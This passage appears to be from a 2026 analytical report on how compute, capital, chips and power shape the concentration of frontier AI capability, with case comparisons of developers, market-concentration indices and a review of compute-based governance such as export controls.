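SpaceX's AI division had chips, money and the fastest builders. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, took more than seven times as much compute to train as GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scored higher a month later. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score within seven months, using little more than 1% as much training compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison reflects SpaceX's methods as much as scale.

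SpaceX did better in 2026, when Interconnects ranked Grok 4.5 fourth. By then it had agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 and 2 together had held about 550,000 at the end of 2025. SpaceX evidently expected to earn more by renting those chips to a rival than by using them itself, at least for a time. Building data centers quickly gave it capacity, but it still needed a model that enough customers wanted.

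### Anthropic and Mistral

Anthropic reached the frontier without owning its data centres. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9, and Anthropic's cloud bill that year was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. Interconnects still ranked Anthropic first in July 2026. A developer therefore doesn't need to own data centres or have more compute than its rivals to reach the frontier.

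Anthropic used probably more than a million H100-equivalents of compute, but the companies it rented from met most of the conditions for it. This supports the claim that someone must meet the conditions but weakens the claim that the developer must do so itself.

Mistral, a French developer, had much less money than the American leaders. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, led a €1.7 billion funding round for it in September 2025, and Anthropic raised about 30 times as much in a single round the following spring. No European developer appears in the Interconnects ranking. That fits the claim that leading takes capital, but Moonshot came third with far less money than the American leaders, so a lack of money alone cannot explain Mistral's absence.

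Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most countries can realistically control where and how they run AI models but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace, which is a problem for governments that want a national champion.

### The seven cases compared

| Developer | Capital | Cloud contracts | Chips | Sites and power | Coordination | Effect on the claim |
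|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1) | Modest | Not essential | Modest | Under 3 megawatts for V3 | Little needed | Damages "needed to match later" |
| Moonshot | Modest | Others can host K3 | Short | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Damages "needed to match later"; supports "needed to serve" |
| Mistral | Modest | Some | Modest | Modest | Limited | Fits "needed to be first", but weakly |
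| Anthropic | Ample by 2026 | Essential | Mostly through landlords | Mostly through landlords | Shared with suppliers | Supports "needed to be first" and "needed to serve", but others can meet the conditions |
| Meta | Ample | Adds to its own capacity | Ample | Ample | Strong | Conditions are not sufficient |
| Amazon | Ample | Sells them | Ample | Ample | Strong | Conditions are not sufficient, but a weak test |
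| SpaceX | Ample | Sells them | Ample | Ample, with legal disputes | Strong | Conditions are not sufficient |

None of the developers with modest means took the lead. This supports the claim that the conditions are necessary for taking the lead, although seven cases are too few to rule out an exception.

### Why scale may no longer protect the leaders

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that spending more on training no longer protects developers from rivals. Each generation of models cost far more than the last but brought smaller gains. GPT-3 gained 20 to 60 percentage points over GPT-2 on language tests, while GPT-4 gained 15 to 20 points over GPT-3 at more than ten times the cost. Developers get most of their training text from the public internet, and DeepSeek published its methods. OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

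Interconnects argues that catching up costs less than inventing because the follower already knows what works, and that open models of nearly the same quality then push down the leaders' prices. This leaves the leaders with less profit to reinvest and makes investors less willing to fund the next model.

Some customers are already switching to cheaper models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), said these can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Taboga reports that a start-up called Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many models, the share of tokens going to the four leading American labs' closed models fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues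 write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 can do many of the tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

The claim of diminishing returns is the weakest part of this case. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so gains in points shrink as models improve. GPT-4 raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from about 70% to 86.4%, which cut the error rate by more than half. Grogan also treats DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million as the cost of R1. OpenAI used a smaller pre-training run for GPT-5 because it had found a better use for its compute, not because it needed less.

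Cheap imitation is a more serious threat. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT quoted in Fast Company Middle East, thinks "the moat is shrinking" because developers now make much of their progress after a model's release, through further training and longer reasoning. Whether that erodes the leaders' advantage depends on how quickly imitators catch up and what they can do with the models they produce.

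### How many months behind

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models. CAISI and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, have also measured it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of the gap by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

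| Source | What it tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
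| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

For its general estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model must score higher than the older closed model. Even six months may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading labs do not release all their best models.

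Interconnects estimates that Kimi K3 narrowed the general gap to perhaps three to five months, but it did less well at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 was given 41 recent software flaws to exploit and never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from them.

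Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla advocates open models, and Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap has grown slightly, from three months in the period to October 2025 to four months in 2026. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, despite frequent announcements that they are catching up.

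### The limits of imitation

A developer with less compute can invent better methods, copy published ones, or train on a stronger model's answers (commonly called distillation). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether these approaches could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

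Smaller developers probably have no advantage in inventing new methods, because testing them takes compute and richer labs can pay more for researchers. Copying helps both sides, since the leaders can read open developers' papers too. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and that delay would account for much of the measured lag.

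Distillation helps the follower most. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the compute gap severalfold, but less than tenfold. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract about 16 million exchanges from Claude. No court has ruled on the accusation. In Interconnects' view, distillation contributed little to K3.

Taboga explains why distillation works less well for long tasks. Suppose a model trained on another's answers has a small chance ε of departing from its teacher's path at each step. Over *T* steps, the chance of at least one departure is:

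*1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ*

If a student model trained on a teacher model's answers has an independent 0.1% chance of error at each step, its chance of making at least one error is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. The teacher's answers contain few examples of how to recover from the student's mistakes. A model learns to recover through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which takes compute. Leading labs also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so imitators see less of what they would most like to copy.

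### Serving users and earning revenue

Open weights move the cost of serving from the developer to whoever hosts the model. K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 accelerators. As a result, few people who can download K3 can run it. Cloud companies can, but they need the same scarce chips, sites and power as everyone else.

Money would not solve Chinese developers' shortage of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre costs about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States, excluding the computing hardware. But the Chinese site could power only 520 of Huawei's large AI systems, compared with 2,154 Nvidia racks at the American site, and would do about half as much training work. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Tencent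 cut its capital spending by a quarter in one year because it could not get enough chips.

Customers pay for reliability, support and legal guarantees as well as the model, and these also favour companies with capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that closed models took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. At those prices, the American labs' 23% share of tokens in July 2026 would bring in about 70% of revenue. OpenRouter is an imperfect guide because most Claude users do not go through it.

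China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, according to Epoch AI. The two American companies have $70 billion of annualised revenue, so the Chinese firms would earn about $7 billion a year, less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter alone. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese companies have tighter capital and less profit to earn at home, which is partly why they compete on cost and look for customers abroad.

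Conglomerates such as Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI out of their other businesses, as Meta does. Independent Chinese developers depend more on investors, who may lose confidence when a rival releases a better model. Zhipu's shares fell 35% and MiniMax's 17% in the two days around K3's release, while Alibaba's fell less than 1%. Chip shares were also falling that week, so K3 may not explain all of the losses, but the companies most exposed to low-cost imitation appear to be those that also imitate other developers' models.

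## How the conditions concentrate AI capability

Several Chinese developers have capable models but too few chips to serve them, while Amazon has an enormous number of chips but no leading model of its own. People who say that a few companies control AI may therefore mean any of three things.

Sales concentration means a few companies receive most of the money or usage. Capability concentration means few actors can build and run the most capable AI systems. Concentrated control over inputs means a few companies or governments decide who gets chips, cloud capacity and electricity. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in sales and capability but own few chips, while TSMC controls a manufacturing step that nearly every accelerator needs but sells no AI models.

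### Measuring concentration layer by layer

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage shares, which gives large companies extra weight. A single company with the whole market scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. The three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory have shares of about 57%, 22% and 21%, which give a score of 3,249 + 484 + 441, or 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it, which is about 2.4 for high-bandwidth memory and between five and six for a market at the 1,800 threshold.

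Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the index for successive layers of the AI supply chain.

| Layer | What the shares measure | HHI | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model developers | Models released in 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Model usage | Usage on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | About 1,150 | 9 |
| Cloud | Cloud revenue in 2025 | 1,410 | 7 |
| Chip design software | Market shares in 2025 | 2,030 | 5 |
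| High-bandwidth memory | Market shares in 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | Market shares in 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML is the only supplier | About 10,000 | 1 |

Markets become much more concentrated closer to the physical inputs, but researchers and competition authorities have mostly studied the models. Akimitsu gives no concentration index for accelerators, but Nvidia's share of about 86% would alone contribute about 7,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

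When the supply of an input is concentrated, its buyers can be hurt by higher prices or by a loss of supply. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ%. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal that some chips need. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a higher price would hardly matter, but a cut-off could stop production. Memory makes up nearly two thirds of the component cost of AI chips, so its buyers are exposed to both higher prices and a loss of supply.

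Concentration at the model layer looks different when calculated by country instead of by company. The score for frontier models rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample, and American ones released 68. The 2026 score covers only 23 models released by July, and Akimitsu treats it as provisional, but it implies that a single country released at least 13 of them.

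### What the index cannot show

An HHI measures concentration in whatever shares the analyst chooses, and that choice can determine the result. Akimitsu's usage score counts a token from a cheap model sorting emails the same as a token from Claude Fable writing software. Chinese models had about 66% of usage on OpenRouter that July, but far less of the industry's revenue.

The index is higher when calculated from revenue. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August. The research newsletter Exponential View put the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion. On these figures, the two companies alone contribute about 1,460 to the index. Using Exponential View's June estimate of $175 billion, they contribute about 1,900. The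 market could therefore fall on either side of the 1,800 line, depending on the estimate of its total size. Anthropic also counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only the portion it receives, so the comparison overstates Anthropic's share.

How the market is defined matters just as much. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that five leading laboratories used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The index for their shares is about 2,200 if the market is those five laboratories, and about 325 if it is all 16 million H100-equivalents then operating worldwide. The higher figure is useful for judging rivalry among frontier developers, and the lower one for judging their weight in the demand for chips.

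A high score does not prove that a company can raise prices, since it may have won customers by being better, and new competitors may be able to enter easily. Buyers may also lack real alternatives even when the score is low. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that models from several companies may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. The index would also treat Google and Anthropic as unrelated competitors, although Google owns a stake in Anthropic and rents chips to it. It does not measure shortages either. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, yet Anthropic had to turn customers away for lack of compute.

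### The argument in five premises

Measurements of today's shares do not show where the industry is heading. The case that the conditions for building frontier AI concentrate capability runs as follows:

1. Capability grows with compute.
2. The cost of that compute outruns most actors' means.
3. Developers must reserve capacity years ahead, which favours those with good credit and close ties to suppliers.
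4. Revenue from frontier models pays for the next round of compute.
5. Cheaper routes do not close the gap.

Capability therefore concentrates in the few developers that can keep paying. This can happen even if no company dominates sales or owns the inputs.

### Does capability follow compute?

The best evidence that more compute produces more capable models comes from scaling laws. Researchers trained language models of many sizes and found that performance improved predictably as training compute increased. Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that this predictability reduces companies' uncertainty when they decide whether to invest. Developers have invested accordingly, and the compute used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

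Compute is a less reliable indicator of which large developer is ahead. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's compute in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents, and its share of the 16 million in operation.

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% confidence interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
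| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

These figures cover compute that the laboratories used for research, training and inference, whoever owned the chips. Google DeepMind had about a third more than Anthropic, and Meta's laboratory had only about a sixth less than Anthropic. Yet Interconnects ranked Anthropic first and Meta sixth the following July. The intervals are wide and the industry can change a lot in seven months, so the mismatch between compute and ranking is only suggestive.

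The ranking also depends on the test. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on general capability, while Claude led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. More compute probably improves any given developer's next model, but developers vary widely in how well they use it. The scaling evidence therefore suggests that competing at the frontier requires a large minimum amount of compute, but it does not imply that the developer with the most chips will lead.

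### Rising fixed costs

Korinek and Vipra divide the cost of a foundation model, their term for a large general-purpose model, into three parts. Training the model is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays however many customers it has. Adapting it to a particular use, such as healthcare, is a smaller fixed cost. Answering each request then costs comparatively little.

This structure creates economies of scale, in which the average cost falls as sales rise. A $2.1 billion training run costs $210 per user if it is spread over 10 million users, and $21 if it is spread over 100 million. The same model can also edit text, plan holidays and find errors in code, which creates economies of scope. A developer with many customers in many industries can therefore afford a larger model than a smaller rival charging the same price can.

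Reasoning models and agents have weakened this effect since Korinek and Vipra wrote, because they use more computation per request. Serving users took about a third of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. Fixed costs still account for most of the rest.

Few actors can pay these costs in full. According to Epoch AI, one gigawatt of servers costs about $38 billion upfront, and five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Korinek and Vipra argue that as the investment needed for a leading model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. They think this increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve a market at lower cost than several. But the AI market is growing too, and in 2024 they could not say whether investment needs or expected profits would grow faster.

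The economist John Sutton gave a reason to doubt that growth alone would make room for more companies. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) he compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Some sold fairly uniform products, such as sugar, and the main cost of entry was an efficient factory. A simple model shows what happens in that case. If *N* identical companies compete by choosing how much to produce, and customers spend *S* a year in total, each company earns *S/N²* before fixed costs. New companies enter until those earnings only just cover the yearly fixed cost *F*, which gives:

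*N = √(S/F)*

With sales of $200 billion and fixed costs of $8 billion, the market supports five companies. If sales quadruple to $800 billion and fixed costs stay the same, it supports ten.

In other industries, companies chose how much to spend on winning customers, mostly through advertising. A larger market made a bigger campaign worthwhile, rivals had to match it, and fixed costs rose with sales. In the example, if fixed costs also quadruple, to $32 billion, the market still supports only five companies. If they rise ninefold, it supports three. Sutton called such spending endogenous sunk costs, endogenous because competition determines their size and sunk because a company cannot recover them. He found that concentration in these industries did not fall towards zero even in very large markets.

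Training compute could play the same role in frontier AI that advertising plays for breakfast cereal, since developers size their training runs by what they think their rivals will spend. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. Its compute for training, research and internal use grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its revenue grew fourteenfold. Because fixed costs grew more slowly than sales, the formula would predict room for more companies. Sutton's theory predicts that developers will instead spend the extra revenue on larger models, and Anthropic has already signed contracts for far more compute.

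The theory also depends on customers rewarding higher quality. You and Bye date a surge in revenue to late 2025, when coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Customers evidently will pay for better models when those models let them do new work. But they are also willing to use open-weight models for routine tasks, which could split the market into a concentrated top end and a cheaper segment with many competitors.

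Sutton's result sets a minimum level of concentration but does not predict a single winner, and the firms that survive need not be today's leaders. xAI ranked third on a widely used leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that someone willing to spend enough can enter the market. They also count 16 laboratories that had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024, 20 months after its release. High costs exclude most actors from the frontier at any given time, but they did not protect OpenAI's early lead for long.

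### Reserving capacity years ahead

Shortages of memory, power and buildings give an advantage to developers that order early. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than supply. In this market, a developer needs lenders and suppliers who will commit before its next model exists.

Established companies find this much easier. Epoch AI observes that even Anthropic's very fast growth could not substitute for a long record of stable income. Guarantees from Broadcom and Google made up for the lack of that record. A newcomer has to find a supplier with a similar interest in its success.

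Suppliers are also directing large numbers of chips through such relationships. Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025. Google designs those chips, and developers whose plans fit Google's have the best chance of getting them.

The strongest evidence against this premise is how quickly Anthropic obtained Colossus 1. Without reserving capacity years in advance, Anthropic added about a quarter to the compute it had been using at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI notes that the yearly rent for Colossus capacity could exceed what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Late buyers can therefore get large amounts of compute if they have a great deal of money and some owner has chips to spare.

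Reservations can also hurt the companies that make them. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) cites reporting that Anthropic had to pay about 80% of its then $518 billion of infrastructure obligations whether or not it used the capacity. If demand for AI fell, established developers would be paying for idle chips while a newcomer with cash rented the surplus cheaply. The need to reserve ahead concentrates capability while the shortage lasts, but could spread it more widely in a slump.

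### From revenue to compute and back

You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute produces better AI. The table shows the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's compute.

| Date | Combined revenue, US$ billion a year | OpenAI's compute, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | 103,000 |
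| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 386,000 |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 1,743,000 |
| August 2026 | 105 | Not estimated |

Over two years the companies' revenue grew about fourteenfold and OpenAI's compute about seventeenfold. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending has grown even faster, reaching close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

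The table alone cannot prove the loop, because revenue, compute and capability would also rise together if investors were paying for everything in the hope of later profits. The companies' losses suggest that investors did pay for much of the early growth. Peterson reports that Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it would take in from 2026 to 2030.

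By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute bill by about $7 billion, so its customers now pay for its compute, though the company still made an operating loss. Revenue also makes lenders and shareholders more willing to provide money that the developer hasn't earned yet.

Peterson calculates how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need in ten years to justify their spring 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion. At that revenue, each company's future cash flows, discounted to the present, would add up to its valuation. The required revenue depends mainly on the return investors demand and the share of revenue the company eventually keeps as cash.

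| Assumptions | OpenAI's revenue in year ten, US$ billion | Anthropic's revenue in year ten, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15% return, 25% of revenue kept | 1,321 | 1,469 |
| 10% return, 40% of revenue kept | 347 | 386 |

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year in the first case and 31% in the second. Both rates are far below its recent growth, but it would have to sustain them for a decade. About three quarters of each company's value in the first case comes from cash flows after the tenth year. If investors stopped believing in profits that distant, the loop would have to be funded from current revenue and would slow sharply.

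Korinek and Vipra compare this competition with the early days of digital platforms, when many companies lost money for years until the market tipped. Most of them then failed or gave up, and one or a few earned monopoly profits. These markets tipped because of economies of scale, network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join), user data that improved the service, and customers' reluctance to switch.

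Foundation models share digital platforms' economies of scale and much of their users' reluctance to switch. Network effects are weaker, because one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. User data helps improve models, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider it the main source of improvement. They add that, unlike a platform, a laboratory with better internal models can use them to build the next generation faster, and may pull further ahead each time.

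Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. But competitors can usually buy access to the same kind of agent once the developer releases it, so the developer's advantage depends on how long it keeps its best models internal.

Sales of frontier AI have concentrated in two companies, but the market has not so far tipped to one of them. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's own products and Microsoft's, which ran on OpenAI's models, took 69% of spending on generative AI. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue. You and Bye estimate that Anthropic and OpenAI now account for most of the frontier market.

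### How much of the world's compute two companies could use

If the loop continues, OpenAI and Anthropic will need a rising share of all AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. Its later estimates for the two companies add up to about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or 18% of an estimated 16 million operating worldwide. The world total is uncertain because nobody knows how long after their sale chips go into service. If the delay averaged six months instead of three, about 12 million would have been operating, and the two companies' share would have been 24%.

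Epoch AI illustrates what faster growth could do. Suppose the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

*share after t years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ*

| Years from start | Share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 2.5 | 41% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 6 | 112% |

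The share doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80% within five, and would exceed 100% in the sixth, so the trend must break by then. It would probably break sooner, because other companies want the chips too. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use it for their own laboratories, for advertising and, in Google's case, for cloud customers. If all five leading laboratories grew their compute a third faster than the world total, they would need every chip in the world in just over three years.

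Once the two companies had no share left to gain, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year to keep up fourfold growth, even though chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of the world's current output. The hyperscalers are already spending almost everything their businesses generate. Epoch AI thinks spending growth this fast would be feasible only if AI were greatly speeding up the whole economy.

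Later data suggest that the example overstates growth in world supply. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Slower supply growth would raise the two companies' share faster if they kept quadrupling their compute, but it would also make quadrupling harder. OpenAI's plans imply some slowing. It expects its data centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025.

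Progress would continue under slower growth, because the stock of chips would keep growing for years even if annual spending stayed flat, and developers could still find better methods. Slower growth could make the frontier easier to contest, since a follower whose compute kept growing would be chasing a slower leader. But it could also leave two companies with 40% or more of the world's compute, and others with no easy way to displace them.

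### Can cheaper routes close the gap?

DeepSeek and Moonshot used far less compute than the leading American companies, and their models were less capable. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to about eight points on Epoch AI's capability index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Four months is a small gap, however, given the difference in resources. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and both increase their compute fourfold a year, the follower will need about 20 months to reach the leader's current level. A follower that trails by only four months in capability has therefore made up most of its disadvantage through published methods, distillation and knowing what works. The premise is true, since a gap remains, but it supports much less concentration than the difference in compute would suggest.

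Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 is weaker evidence against this concentration than it first appears. Axios points out that the model rivalled the leaders on key benchmarks ten weeks after Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But Amodei was talking about hacking, which was Kimi K3's weak point.

Capabilities also become cheaper to use once developers have reached them. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Many more companies can therefore afford to use a capability a year after it first appears, even though fewer can afford to build the next frontier model.

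Together, the five premises support the conclusion that while compute is scarce, a few developers will probably reach new capabilities first and be able to serve them to the most users. Their exclusive hold on each capability has recently lasted months rather than years. That may still be long enough for hackers to exploit flaws before defenders have the same tools, and for the developers to earn much of the revenue that pays for the next model.

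## Concentration and public oversight

If a few developers reach each new capability first, regulators have fewer companies to find and inspect, which some researchers see as an advantage. Others expect companies with so much money and computing power to escape scrutiny or influence it. The two sides disagree partly about what governments can observe, whom they can legally compel and what outsiders can check.

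### Why compute looked governable

The best-known case for supervising AI through its hardware comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Four of the authors worked at OpenAI. They argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI:

- It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of power.
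- It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone who holds a copy of an algorithm can make another.
- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
- Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
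| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supplier concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements by Sastry and colleagues, not measurements. They matter most before a model exists, because once a developer has trained one, someone can steal or publish the weights, after which a copy can run on far less hardware than the training took. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to watch development as well as use.

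Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI chips with nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He proposes that developers first notify the government of a planned frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as they would for a rocket launch. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate the chips.

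### What became of the proposals

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large computing clusters and training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Sastry and colleagues also wanted cloud companies to check who their customers were, as banks do. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed such a rule, which also covered the reporting of large training runs. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the rule applied to foreign customers, so the government would have learned nothing from it about an American developer renting from an American cloud.

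A rule scheduled to take effect on 19 November 2026 brings back customer checks as part of export controls. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting them in Southeast Asia (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. They must also keep records of the data centre's customer checks. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, they must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before selling (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

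The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The rule would therefore cover a rented cluster much smaller than the 2,048 chips of roughly that speed that DeepSeek used to train V3.

The rule also creates a partial version of the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues suggested. American companies can ship advanced chips to their own operations in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil without a licence if they file monthly reports on the product, quantity and destination.

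A court could still find that the department lacks this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had pushed for a bill that would let it regulate the practice. Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

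Nvidia has told customers it will not sell to any that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. The rule shows how effectively a dominant supplier could enforce a policy, but Nvidia chose the 50% figure itself and no regulator has to defend it.

Satellite images and permits are still enough to find the largest sites, but they cannot show what the chips are doing. For example, SpaceX and Anthropic both use Colossus 2, and their work looks the same in a satellite image.

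Using compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny has worked less well. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 500 trillion trillion operations for Grok 4, 64 trillion trillion for GPT-5 and 6 trillion trillion for Kimi K2.5. A threshold of 100 trillion trillion would have flagged Grok 4 but missed GPT-5, which scored higher, and Kimi K2.5, which matched Grok 4's score. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, which would catch GPT-5 but still miss Kimi K2.5. Sastry and colleagues anticipated this problem, listing algorithmic progress among the limits of their approach.

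### Why concentration might weaken scrutiny

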